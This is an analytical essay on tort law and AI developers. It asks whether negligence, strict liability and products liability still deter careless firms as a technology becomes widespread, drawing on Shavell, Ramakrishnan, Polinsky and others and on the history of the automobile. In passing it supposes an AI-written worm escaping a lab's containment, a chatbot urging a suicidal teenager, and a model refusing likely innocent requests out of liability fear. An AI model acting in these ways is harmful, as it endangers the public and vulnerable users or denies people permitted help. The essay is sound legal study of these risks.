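# Does liability deterrence weaken as an AI technology becomes ubiquitous?

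## How tort liability is supposed to make developers careful

Tort law lets a person who suffers a wrong, other than a breach of contract, sue the wrongdoer for money. A driver who carelessly hits a cyclist, for example, commits a tort. The payment compensates the cyclist, and the prospect of having to pay gives other drivers a reason to be careful. Lawyers and economists call this second effect deterrence. In the United States, tort law comes mainly from judges deciding cases, state by state, so it covers a new technology before any legislature has written a statute about it.

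The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), called the advance regulation of the most powerful AI models "anemic" and concluded that tort law would largely govern their development until that changed. Whether tort law can do this job depends partly on whether it still deters careless developers once their products are widely used. Deterrence might weaken with wider use because strict liability applies mainly to uncommon activities, industry practice shapes the legal standard of care, people get used to risks, and lawmakers protect what society relies on.

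### What a plaintiff has to prove

The default rule is negligence, which makes people pay only for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A plaintiff (the person who sues) must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her injury, and that courts award money for that kind of injury.

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which researchers at an AI company test a new model by prompting it to write a computer worm. The worm exploits a hole in the company's containment, escapes, and damages millions of machines. The owner of a damaged machine would have little trouble establishing duty, because a company owes reasonable care to everyone whose person or property it foreseeably puts at risk, including people who aren't its customers. She would also have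 to show that a reasonable developer would have contained the worm better (breach) and that this lapse led to the damage (causation). Causation can be the hardest part to prove in AI cases. For example, if a thief uses an AI system to help steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

Duty becomes a serious obstacle to a negligence claim when the loss is purely financial or emotional. If a careless developer's AI sales agent malfunctions and defrauds a shopper, Ramakrishnan thinks the shopper has no negligence claim against the developer under existing doctrine. Defendants also dispute duty when a third person did the harm, as OpenAI has done in a suit over a 2025 university shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

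Under strict liability, the owner of the damaged machine would not have to prove breach. The owner would win by showing that the company's worm did the damage, however good the containment had been. American courts apply strict liability to only a few classes of harm. The standard example is blasting. A demolition contractor who uses the right charge and clears the street still has to pay if a rock goes through a windshield. Blasting is an abnormally dangerous activity, meaning one that stays highly risky even with reasonable care and is not in common usage. Keeping a tiger is another example. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil uses both to argue that developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) should also be strictly liable.

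### How much care is reasonable

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed the negligence standard as a formula. A person who skips a precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L, where B is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, P is the probability of a loss without it, and L is the size of the loss. Few precautions remove a risk altogether, so in practice P has to be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability.

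In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002), the Harvard economist Steven Shavell gives an example in which an accident would cost the victim 100.

| Precautions | Cost | Chance of accident | Expected loss | Injurer's expected bill, strict liability | Injurer's expected bill, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 6 |

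Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the expected loss by 5, so Hand's test requires it. High care costs another 3 but lowers the expected loss by only 2 more, so the test does not require it. An injurer who minimizes his own costs chooses moderate care under either rule. Under strict liability, he pays for both precautions and accidents, and their total is lowest at moderate care. Under negligence, he does not have to pay for accidents if he takes moderate care, so victims bear the remaining expected loss of 10.

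Shavell claims that juries weigh risk against the burden of precautions roughly as if they did this arithmetic, though nobody supposes they actually do it. California's standard instruction tells jurors to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted. Evidence of custom, the precautions that firms in an industry usually take, often guides them.

Mistakes by juries can also make firms more careful. Shavell varies the example so that high care costs 5 and lowers the chance of an accident to 9 percent. He supposes that courts misjudge a defendant's care by one level a third of the time in each possible direction, and by two levels one time in twenty. The injurer's expected cost is then 9.3 with no care, 6.3 with moderate care and 5.45 with high care, so the injurer takes more care than the standard requires to reduce the risk of being wrongly found negligent. Shavell suspects that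 uncertainty about the standard itself, which has a similar effect, matters especially for firms using new technology. If he is right, part of the pressure that negligence liability puts on a young industry comes from firms not knowing what a jury will demand, and that part should ease as the standard becomes clearer.

### How carefully, and how much

The danger of driving depends on how carefully and how far people drive. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) calls these the care level and the activity level. The care level is the precaution someone takes while doing a thing, such as slowing for curves, and the activity level is how much they do it, such as the miles they drive in a year. In negligence suits, courts examine the care level and mostly ignore the activity level. Under negligence, a careful driver who doubles his mileage owes nothing for the accidents he causes,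 even though he causes roughly twice as many.

The same applies to a firm's sales. In another of Shavell's examples, a product costs 10 to make, plus 2 to make carefully, and even a carefully made unit causes an expected 3 of harm to strangers. Competition drives the price down to the firm's own costs. The price is 12 under negligence, because a careful firm doesn't pay for accidents, and 15 under strict liability, because it does. If five potential buyers value the product at 40, 20, 17, 13 and 11, the first three buy at a price of 15. At 12 the fourth buys too, although the unit is worth only 13 to him and its total cost, including the expected harm, is 15.

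When a technology spreads to more people, whether they use it or only live with its effects, its activity level rises. A negligence rule that worked perfectly would therefore keep each copy of a product reasonably safe without restraining the number of copies. Strict liability does restrain the number, because the firm pays for the harm that remains despite reasonable care and raises its price to cover the cost.

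Courts deciding negligence cases leave out activity levels because they are hard to judge. To find that a man drove too much, a judge would have to know what his trips were worth to him. To find that a firm sold too much, a judge would have to compare production costs with the product's value to its buyers, as a central planner would. Under strict liability, the firm makes this comparison itself. The choice between negligence and strict liability matters little for mowing lawns, where reasonable care removes most of the danger, but a great deal for blasting, where it does not.

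Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about how far this limit protects an AI developer. Weil maintains that negligence does not cover failures that no known precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan replies that a jury can find it careless to release a model at all when a large risk remains, citing *Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 Pennsylvania decision under which a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan has the better argument about the decision to release, but his reply does much less to address the scale of use. If a jury would accept the release as reasonable, it is hard to imagine it finding the developer negligent for serving a ten-millionth user. Shavell notes that courts never hold firms liable for having produced too much.

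### Buyers, strangers and defective products

Competition for customers can also make firms careful, even without liability. Suppose the victims in the last example are the firm's own customers, who understand the risk and bear their own losses. A firm that skips the precautions can charge 10, but its customers expect 9 of damage, so the product really costs them 19. A careful competitor charges 12 and its customers expect 3 of damage, for a total of 15. Customers choose the careful firm, and the careless one goes out of business without being sued.

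None of this helps a stranger, who has no purchase to withhold. The owner of the worm-damaged machine may never have heard of the company whose model wrote the worm. A buyer has no selfish reason to pay 2 more to spare a stranger 6 of expected harm, so the pressure to prevent this kind of harm has to come mostly from courts or regulators.

Buyers often cannot judge the risks of complicated goods. Products liability, the law on harm from defective products, addresses this problem. A maker is strictly liable for a manufacturing defect, such as a cracked neck on one bottle in a sound batch. Flaws in an AI model usually appear in every copy, which makes them design defects. American courts use two tests for these. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable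 alternative design would have reduced the risk at acceptable cost. Makers can also be liable for failing to warn of risks.

A plaintiff must prove different things under each test. If a chatbot's replies urged a suicidal teenager to kill himself, his parents could point to the replies under the consumer expectations test and let the jury decide whether anyone expects that from a chatbot. Under the risk-utility test, they would need to propose an alternative design, perhaps monitoring that detects signs of distress, and show that it was worth its cost. This applies Hand's formula to a design, so Shavell counts design cases as negligence. Ramakrishnan calls the consumer expectations test arguably the only strict form of design liability, but notes that in many of the cases where courts apply it, the failure is so flagrant that a jury could infer carelessness anyway. The standard can also change,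 since what people expect of a product depends on their experience of it.

### Damages, and firms that cannot pay

A losing defendant pays compensatory damages, a sum meant to equal the victim's loss. If every victim sued and won, the firm would pay for all the harm it caused. Many victims never sue, because they cannot identify who injured them or because litigation costs too much. If victims sue over only half of a firm's accidents, and each accident does $10,000 of harm, the firm expects to pay $5,000 per accident. Its liability share, the fraction of its product's harm that it expects to pay for, is one half. Doubling the award in those suits would restore its incentive to be careful.

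Punitive damages, which courts add to compensation, could make up for the victims who never identify the firm that harmed them. In practice, judges and juries award them for outrageous conduct, such as reckless indifference to other people's safety. A firm whose conduct is no worse than mediocre will not face them, even if its victims rarely identify it.

A defendant is judgment-proof when damages exceed its assets and insurance. Shavell points out that such a firm treats any loss greater than its assets as if it were equal to them, so larger awards do not make it more careful. He has in mind large companies as well as poor ones, including the maker of a widely distributed product that turns out to be toxic. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI developer with $5 billion in assets and a possible catastrophe that would do $200 billion of damage.

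| Safety program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus expected harm to everyone | Cost plus expected loss to the firm, strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

Everyone else would want the comprehensive program, but a firm that counts only its own money chooses the basic one, since bankruptcy costs it $5 billion whether the damage comes to $6 billion or $200 billion. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence does better here because a firm that has taken reasonable care owes nothing, which gives it a reason to be careful. By his own figures, though, negligence gets the firm no further than the advanced program. If juries regard that program as reasonable care, the firm will buy it, because it costs $50 million, against $60 million for the basic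 program and the risk of bankruptcy. If juries insist on the comprehensive program, the firm does better to spend $10 million on the basic one and risk bankruptcy. No liability rule can induce a purely self-interested firm to spend more on avoiding a judgment than it expects the judgment to cost.

### What can reach AI developers now

In Ramakrishnan's assessment, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Products liability applies if a court decides that an AI system is a product rather than a service. Van der Merwe and colleagues reported in 2024 that courts had usually not treated software as a product unless it came inside a physical object. Ramakrishnan finds that no state court has clearly settled whether AI is a product, though the first court to rule specifically on AI models favored treating them as products. Law360's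 *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI is disputing that ChatGPT is a product. Even where courts treat AI as a product, products liability will exclude harm from models that a company uses only internally, from stolen models, and from many models that developers give away.

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities has been proposed for AI but not adopted. Weil advocates it, as does Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*. Abraham and Sharkey's *Untangling AI Liability* (2026) would apply negligence, products liability, strict liability or new legislation to different kinds of AI harm. Precedent would make strict liability hard for judges to adopt, because courts have generally refused to apply the rule to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them, and the rule excludes activities in common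 usage. A legislature could override both limits. The model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) aims to do so by making frontier developers strictly liable when they cause catastrophic harm.

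## Three answers to the question

When a product grows from a million users to a billion, the threat of lawsuits might become a weaker or a stronger deterrent for its maker. It might also matter little, if customers and regulators already make the firm careful. There are serious arguments for each view.

### Spread weakens liability

A technology can stop being subject to strict liability as it spreads, because the rule for abnormally dangerous activities excludes those in common usage. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, imagines a community in which one person does something dangerous to the neighbors. Courts could hold that person strictly liable. If many residents take up the same activity, each creates the same danger as before, but the activity is now common, so negligence governs all of them. A single firm can get the same protection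 if its operations are pervasive, as a gas company's pipelines are in the towns it serves. Shavell thinks the restriction is a mistake because it removes strict liability from the dangers people meet most often. The restriction does not apply to products liability, so it does not protect the maker of a defective product from an injured buyer's claim. It does affect proposals to treat frontier AI as abnormally dangerous, since it is hard to call a model uncommon if much of the population uses it every day.

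Industry custom can also weaken deterrence. When a technology is new, there is hardly any industry practice, so a jury has to work out what a careful firm would have done. Once dozens of firms sell similar products, a defendant can show that its competitors leave out the same precaution. If juries accept this as good evidence of reasonable care, an industry whose members all skimp can keep the standard low without any agreement among them. Some proposals for AI would make custom binding. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes a compromise in which companies or a standards body would set best practices, and a company that followed them would be effectively safe from suit. But he warns that limits on liability have tended to erode over time, and that this one might too.

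People get used to risks as well. A claim under the consumer-expectations test becomes harder to win as buyers learn what a product does, because they don't expect safety from a product they know is dangerous. Courts also weigh the obviousness of a danger in the maker's favor when they judge a design. An injury that supports a claim in a product's early years can therefore fail to support one later. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* raises the possibility that product liability is biased against novel risks, since courts find innovative products harder to judge than existing ones. The paper's concern is that such a bias discourages innovation, but it would also mean that a product faces its heaviest liability while it is new and that the pressure eases with age even if the product gets no safer.

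Lawmakers also protect technologies they are afraid to lose. A legislature that would let lawsuits bankrupt a toy company will hesitate to let them bankrupt the last firm making a vaccine, and Congress did step in to protect vaccine makers in the 1980s. Ball lists COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches, cell phone towers and internet communications among the technologies that have had some kind of liability waiver. Some of these examples are weak evidence that dependence leads to protection. Congress protected websites from suits over their users' posts in 1996, when most Americans were not yet online, and few people depend on rocket launches as they depend on vaccines. Ball claims that innovative technologies are very often the ones with limited exposure to lawsuits. If he is right, some technologies became common partly because lawmakers had protected them early, before anyone depended on them.

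### Spread strengthens liability

Lawsuits need evidence, and evidence improves as more people use a product. Suppose a drug triples the risk of an illness that normally affects one person in 10,000 each year. Among 10,000 users, doctors would see about three cases a year instead of one, which could be chance. Among 10 million, they would see 3,000 instead of 1,000. Nobody could tell which 1,000 of those patients would have fallen ill anyway, but a plaintiff only has to show that the drug more likely than not caused her illness, and for each of these patients the odds are two to one that it did.

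Scale also makes suits worth funding. American plaintiffs usually hire injury lawyers on contingency: the lawyer takes a share of the winnings, typically a quarter to a third, and gets nothing if the client loses. Much of what the lawyer invests in a case is the same for one client as for a thousand, because a design defect is present in every unit a company sells, and the same engineers and company records can prove it for everyone.

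Suppose proving a defect costs $2 million, each victim has a claim worth $30,000, the lawyer takes a third, and the chance of winning is one half. The lawyer's expected fee is then $5,000 per client, so the suit is profitable only with more than 400 clients. If the product injures one user in 100,000, it must have over 40 million users before the suit is worth bringing, even if every victim signs up. With 1 million users, there would be ten victims and no suit, so the firm's liability share would be zero. On these assumptions, that share rises as the product becomes more widely used.

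The effect is strongest for serious injuries. The economists Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, give the example of a badly designed water heater that leaks and costs each owner $100 to clean up. Nobody would sue alone over $100. Class actions, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, were meant to solve this by combining small claims into one worth a lawyer's time. The law professors Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, report that since the late 1990s American courts have overwhelmingly refused class actions in products liability cases. Lawyers still group individual cases informally, but those cases involve large claims. A defect that costs each of a billion users $5 does $5 billion of harm but may never lead to a products liability suit.

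A state attorney general can sometimes fill this gap by suing over harm to the state's residents as a whole, or over the state's own costs, so no single resident's claim has to be worth much. States sued cigarette makers this way in the 1990s.

Once lawyers take up a product, suits can multiply quickly. Makers of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough faced an average of two suits a year from 1978 to 1980 and 217 a year from 1985 to 1987, according to Polinsky and Shavell. The vaccine was already in general use in the earlier period, so its wide use made the increase possible but doesn't explain why it happened when it did.

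Evidence from one suit can also help later plaintiffs. In American civil procedure, a plaintiff can demand the defendant's relevant internal documents, which sometimes reveal that the firm knew of a danger and didn't disclose it. Goldberg and Zipursky think that reporters sometimes get the story behind a dangerous product only because someone sued, and that the coverage then alerts customers and regulators. But Ramakrishnan warns that fear of tort suits can discourage frontier AI developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models. If a developer never runs a test, plaintiffs have no results to obtain. A developer with a billion users would presumably be more discouraged than one with a thousand, because many more plaintiffs could use each damaging document.

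A crowded market also gives plaintiffs better designs to compare a product with. Under the risk-utility test, pointing to a competitor's product that already has a feature is much cheaper than proving that an untried design would have worked. Once some carmakers fit electronic stability control, which reduces skids and rollovers, a driver hurt in a rollover can cite it against a maker that left it out. Industry practice can therefore hurt a firm that lags behind its rivals, even though it protects one that is no worse than they are.

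### An illustration: fixed and per-user precautions

If the liability share does fall as a product spreads, how much this matters depends on what precautions cost. The following example uses invented numbers.

A firm can take either or both of two precautions, each of which cuts expected harm by $1 per user a year. One costs a fixed $50 million a year, and the other costs $0.40 per user. If the firm's liability share is s and it has N users, either precaution saves it sN dollars a year in expected payments.

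The firm adopts the fixed-cost precaution only if sN exceeds $50 million, which requires s to be above 0.5 with 100 million users but only above 0.05 with 1 billion. It adopts the per-user precaution only if s exceeds 0.4, at any scale. Suppose the product grows from 100 million users to 1 billion while s falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

| | 100 million users, s = 0.5 | 1 billion users, s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
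| Liability that either precaution saves the firm | $50 million | $200 million |
| Cost of the fixed precaution | $50 million | $50 million |
| Cost of the per-user precaution | $40 million | $400 million |

The fixed precaution just breaks even at the start, and by the end it saves the firm four times what it costs. The per-user precaution was worth taking at the start but no longer is for the firm, even though it would prevent $1 billion of harm for $400 million. For an AI developer, testing a model for dangerous abilities before release is mostly a fixed cost, while the cost of paying people to review worrying conversations grows with the number of users. A developer in this position would therefore keep testing its models but stop reviewing conversations.

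The firm's total payments are a poor guide to deterrence, because they can reach record levels even as its incentive to protect each user weakens. In this example, if harm per user stays the same, total payments grow fourfold, since the number of users rises tenfold and the share of harm the firm pays for falls by only 60 percent.

The example assumes that the firm pays in proportion to the harm it causes, as it would under strict liability. The firm then has a reason to consider every precaution, including ones that a court could not easily assess. Shavell illustrates this with a construction company deciding whether to replace an old crane with a safer one. Strict liability encourages the company to replace the crane because it pays for any crane accident, but under negligence it may keep the old one, knowing that a plaintiff would struggle to prove that it clearly needed a new one.

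Under negligence, a technology's spread affects deterrence by changing the standard of care. Learned Hand's test would raise that standard for precautions with a fixed cost. With 40 million users, the fixed precaution costs $50 million and prevents $40 million of harm, so the test does not require it. With 100 million users, it prevents $100 million of harm, so the test requires it. The test requires the per-user precaution at any scale, because it costs $0.40 per user and prevents $1 of harm per user. A jury that knew these figures and applied the test would require more of a firm as it grew. If the jury instead went by what competitors do, and no competitor took either precaution, the firm could skip both at any size.

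### Liability adds little for widely sold products

Polinsky and Shavell doubt that pressure from product liability matters much for the safety of many popular products. They use "product liability" to mean a manufacturer's liability to its own customers under any legal theory. Its safety benefit, as they measure it, is only the care it induces beyond what customers and regulators would have induced anyway.

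Firms can lose many of their customers when their products seem dangerous. Tylenol's market share fell from 35 percent to 5 percent in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Audi's American sales fell by 69 percent after reports that its cars accelerated on their own, although a government study later blamed the drivers. Polinsky and Shavell argue that this market pressure is strongest on products that sell in large numbers, because reporters take more interest in a popular car than in a local manufacturer's space heaters, and a large firm has more sales to lose. Regulators also concentrate on popular products and receive more reports about them. On this view, as a product spreads, liability becomes less necessary, whether or not it also becomes weaker.

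They support the argument with studies of light aircraft, motor vehicles and the vaccine mentioned above, which found no measurable safety gain from a large increase in product liability litigation. They also admit that customers respond weakly to harm that is small, rare, slow to appear, hard to trace or concealed. Liability could help in those cases. For example, a lawnmower maker might fit a shield against flying stones for fear of a lawsuit, even if buyers did not see its value and no regulator required it. But Polinsky and Shavell point out that a court may also miss the shield's value, because it lacks the same information that buyers and regulators lacked.

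Polinsky and Shavell weigh these benefits against the cost of litigation. In one national survey, victims received only 46 cents of each dollar that defendants paid in the tort system. Polinsky and Shavell compare this to a cash machine that charges a $100 fee to withdraw $100.

Legal costs also push prices above the level that reflects a product's risk. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a widget costs $10 to make and does an average of $1 of harm to its owner, so its true cost is $11. If litigation costs the firm and the buyer $0.40 each per widget, the buyer faces an effective price of $11.80. Someone who values the widget at $11.50 does not buy it, even though it is worth $0.50 more to them than its true cost.

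Liability can still improve buying decisions on balance if buyers badly misjudge the risk. Let H be the expected harm and λ the fraction by which buyers underestimate it. Without liability, buyers underestimate the product's cost by λH. With liability, and with legal costs of H/3 on each side, they overestimate it by (2 − λ)H/3. If the demand curve is a straight line, the loss to society grows with the square of the error, so the two losses are equal when λ = (2 − λ)/3, or λ = 1/2. Liability therefore makes purchases worse unless buyers underestimate the risk by more than half or, by the same method, think it is more than twice its actual size.

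Polinsky and Shavell conclude that product liability is often not worth its cost for widely sold products, and that it is easier to justify for products with few buyers. They do not extend the argument to people who never bought the product and so have no purchases to withhold. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion in the quarter of the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989 to $23.6 billion in the next. An AI developer whose model damages the computers of people who never used it is in the same position, so the argument gives little reason to shield it from their claims.

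Goldberg and Zipursky's most damaging reply is that all the studies test what courts gained by moving from negligence to liability for defective products. None compares either system with one in which customers could not sue at all. If the threat of negligence suits had already made manufacturers careful, adding more liability would show little effect, but removing all of it might still be dangerous. Goldberg and Zipursky add that aircraft and vaccines are unusual products. A plane's basic function is to stay in the air, so its maker has a strong reason to prevent crashes even without liability.

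Goldberg and Zipursky also doubt that customers and regulators would press as hard if nobody could sue. Lawsuits give reporters stories and can expose a regulator who has been lax. Customers learn about defects slowly. Defective Firestone tires probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the recall. Without a legal duty to avoid injuring consumers, Goldberg and Zipursky think norms would slip, with buyers expecting less safety and employees finding it easier to excuse carelessness. This would worsen the effect of familiarity, because the lack of liability would have partly caused the public's lower expectations.

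A rule that depended on how widely a product sells would also be hard to draw. Goldberg and Zipursky imagine two people who suffer the same burns when their suits, made of the same flammable cloth, catch fire. Under such a rule, the one with a custom-made suit could sue and the one with a department-store suit could not. Goldberg and Zipursky also defend the right to sue on grounds other than deterrence. Customers can avoid a dangerous product and regulators can fine its maker, but neither response makes the firm answer to the person it injured.

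In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, their rejoinder to Goldberg and Zipursky, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) say that the value of product liability depends on the product, and that they did not want to abolish it for all widely sold products. They observe that Goldberg and Zipursky cite no study showing that product liability has reduced accident rates, and that they call the case for it easy without counting its costs. Polinsky and Shavell concede that liability would do more for safety if there were no regulation, but think it is fairer to compare liability with better regulation.

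The studies cannot show that popular products would stay safe without tort law, and Goldberg and Zipursky cannot show how much safer tort law makes products. The evidence supports only the narrow conclusion that extra litigation seems to add little where buyers are alert and a regulator is strong. Polinsky and Shavell's examples are cars, aircraft and drugs, which have federal safety regulators with large staffs or detailed rules. If Ramakrishnan is right that advance regulation of frontier AI is anemic, then frontier AI lacks the strong regulator that their argument depends on.

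### Where the answers part

The answers differ partly because they concern different quantities. A firm's share of liability can fall while its total payments rise, and either can happen without changing how careful the firm is. The history of older technologies can still help settle several points.

If common use and familiarity protect firms, a given kind of injury should become harder to sue over as the product spreads. If scale mainly helps plaintiffs, suits should be rare at first and then multiply, with each one making the next cheaper to bring. Automobiles and tobacco spread early and widely enough to test both predictions.

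The answers also differ on who sets the standard of care. A jury that weighs costs against harm should demand more fixed-cost safety work as a firm grows, whereas a jury that defers to custom will demand only what the industry already does. Pharmaceuticals raise a similar question about legislatures and regulators. A drug that millions of people need may win its maker legal protection, but it may also attract enough scrutiny to make that protection less harmful.

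Polinsky and Shavell's view depends on whether lawsuits change what firms do beyond what customers and regulators already get them to do. Software is an unusually direct test because it became a mass product with very little liability. If customers alone can make the sellers of popular products careful, they should have made software sellers careful.

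## Automobiles and the rule that common activities escape strict liability

Cars hurt people even when everyone drives carefully, and most American adults drive. American courts could have held drivers strictly liable for hitting pedestrians, as they hold blasters strictly liable for the harm they cause, but they chose negligence. Carmakers' liability, however, grew. In 1910 a maker owed almost no legal duty to a driver who had bought the car from a dealer. By the late 1970s most American courts expected makers to plan for crashes that their customers caused.

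### Two conditions for strict liability

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers, publishes summaries of judge-made law called Restatements. They do not bind courts that have not adopted them, but American judges rely on them heavily. Under Section 20 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, published in 2010, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm despite reasonable care and is not "one of common usage." An activity in common usage therefore escapes strict liability however dangerous it is.

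The drafters explained the second condition in an official note, comment j. An activity is common if a large fraction of the community carries it on, as with driving. An activity carried on by a single company is also common if it is pervasive, as with an electric utility's wires. Courts have applied the idea broadly. Shavell reports that they have counted running a dam, storing petroleum, hauling hazardous substances and setting off fireworks as common activities, and that they have disagreed about whether spraying pesticides is one.

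The Second Restatement, from 1977, made common usage only one of six factors. Courts also considered how high the risk was, how great the harm was likely to be, whether reasonable care could remove the risk, whether the activity suited its location, and whether its dangers outweighed its value to the community. A very dangerous activity could therefore qualify for strict liability even if it was common. The law professor Kenneth Simons, in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, called that test "spongy and indeterminate." The Third Restatement's test is easier to apply, but it rules out strict liability for any activity in common usage. Many state courts still use the six factors, so a plaintiff's chances depend partly on where she sues.

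Whether an activity counts as common also depends on how the judge describes it. In *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972), a tank trailer broke loose from a truck on a Washington State highway, and a seventeen-year-old who drove into the spilled gasoline burned to death. Driving a truck is common, but the state's Supreme Court described the activity as hauling gasoline in bulk along a highway and imposed strict liability.

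### Shavell's case against the rule

Shavell traces the exclusion of common activities to the first Restatement of Torts (1938). He found no earlier statement of it in 163 American decisions bearing on strict liability or in the main treatises of the period. Courts had held people strictly liable for ordinary things, such as a cesspool that fouled a neighbor's well and a train that derailed into a house. The earliest version he found is in a 1934 draft of the Restatement, which excluded activities with a purpose "common to the mass of mankind." The surviving minutes of the drafters' meetings stop in 1933, so one can only guess at their reasons.

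Shavell conjectures that the exclusion gave the drafters a simple way to keep strict liability narrow. Tort lawyers of the time paid little attention to preventing accidents, and judges worried about burdening industry. In 1873, New York's highest court refused to hold a company strictly liable for an exploding boiler, writing, "We must have factories, machinery, dams, canals and railroads."

He found no other country that exempts common activities from strict liability. In 1994 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided a case about a tannery whose chemical had polluted Cambridge's water supply. The tannery's village had had tanneries for more than 350 years. The tannery won because it could not have foreseen the pollution, but the Lords added that the chemical's common use in the industry would not have protected it. France's leading decision on strict liability, from 1930,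 concerned a department store's delivery truck that hit a girl. French and German drivers usually have to pay a blameless pedestrian whom they injure, even if they drove carefully.

Shavell's main objection is that strict liability affects a firm the same way no matter how many other firms there are. A blasting company that has to pay for harm will spend $1,000 on a barrier that cuts expected harm by $5,000, whether it is the only blaster in the state or one of hundreds.

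Shavell also compares pet snakes with cars, supposing that keeping a poisonous snake endangers the neighbors as much as driving endangers cyclists. The law holds the few snake owners strictly liable but not the millions of drivers, though motor vehicle accidents killed 5,376 pedestrians and 818 cyclists in 2015. He argues that society would be better off under the opposite rule, with strict liability only for common dangers.

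He expects strictly liable drivers to put their phones away more often, slow down in parking lots and avoid roads full of cyclists, because courts can rarely check such behavior after an accident. Delivery companies might combine loads to reduce mileage. He infers this from how people respond to incentives and cites no accident rates from countries that hold drivers strictly liable. Most drivers also have insurance, which weakens the incentive unless their premiums reflect these habits. The exclusion probably weakens deterrence on the roads somewhat, but we can't tell from this argument by how much.

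### What defenders of the rule say

The best-known defense of the rule is based on fairness. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, argued that victims should recover when someone exposes them to a risk "greater in degree and different in order" from the risks they impose in return. Two pilots flying in the same area endanger each other about equally, so neither should have to pay for a collision unless they were negligent. A homeowner under the flight path doesn't endanger the pilot, so the pilot should pay if the plane hits the house. Between drivers, strict liability would only exchange the risk of suffering a loss for the risk of having to pay for someone else's.

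Comment j uses the same idea to explain why driving escapes strict liability, because the many people who drive impose its risks on each other. That reasoning fits collisions between cars, but the exclusion also covers injuries to a pedestrian who owns no car and puts drivers in very little danger. Shavell makes the same objection about railroads that carry chlorine and companies that transmit gas. Their operations count as common, but the people who live beside them impose no comparable risk in return.

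He also doubts that reciprocity, where it exists, is a good reason to withhold strict liability. Suppose every farmer in a district burns off underbrush, and fires that spread cost each of them $500 a year. A precaution costing each farmer $100 would prevent these losses, but it leaves no evidence, so courts cannot enforce it through negligence. Under strict liability every farmer would take the precaution and be $400 better off. Fletcher would leave the farmers under negligence because their risks are mutual, although all of them would prefer strict liability.

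Comment j gives a second reason, that the benefits of a common activity are likely to be widely shared. Simons points out that it is hard to tell who benefits from an activity. Blasting lowers the cost of buildings for everyone, while a household gets nothing from its neighbor's dog. Yet blasters face strict liability, while owners of apparently peaceful dogs traditionally do not. By 2009, about half the states had statutes making owners strictly liable for bites even by dogs with no history of aggression, so legislatures have been willing to impose strict liability on a very common activity.

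The drafters also thought the law should respect public attitudes, and that people accept familiar risks more easily than new ones. Some writers add that people guard against dangers they know. Shavell answers that if their caution makes an activity safe, it escapes strict liability under the first condition, which requires a highly significant risk. The common-usage condition matters only for activities that remain dangerous despite everyone's caution.

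Judge Richard Posner and other economically minded writers have defended excluding common activities from strict liability. They argue that these activities are valuable, so strict liability would do little to reduce them. Shavell replies that people who value driving can still drive fewer miles. He gives more weight to the concern that strict liability discourages activities that benefit outsiders. If a blasting job does strangers $5,000 of expected harm and $1,000 of good, its price should rise by $4,000. Strict liability raises the price by $5,000, while negligence doesn't raise it. Shavell proposes strict liability with a $1,000 subsidy.

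Ramakrishnan doubts that this could work for AI, because nobody could predict all the uses of a general-purpose model well enough to set the subsidy. A general subsidy also wouldn't change the developer's incentives in particular cases. If a user asks for code that is probably for an innocent purpose but could help an attacker, a strictly liable developer is better off having the model refuse, however large its annual subsidy. This is a serious objection to strict liability for everything an AI system does, but it does not explain why common activities should be exempt when uncommon ones are not, since uncommon activities can also benefit outsiders.

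### Drivers and owners

The first plaintiffs to ask for stricter rules on cars compared them to animals. In *Lewis v. Amorous* (1907), a Georgia court rejected the argument that a car's owner should be liable in the way that the owner of a ferocious animal is, saying that the thing to fear was "the ferocity of those who drive them." The court also joked that few judges in the state were paid enough to own a car.

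That joke bears on whether spread weakens liability, because Americans had registered only about 140,000 cars by 1907, roughly one for every 600 people, and the rule excluding common activities from strict liability was still 31 years away. Drivers therefore escaped strict liability while cars were rare. Wide use may explain why American courts never reconsidered, but it cannot explain the original choice, so the car is a weaker example of a technology escaping strict liability by becoming common than its place in comment j suggests.

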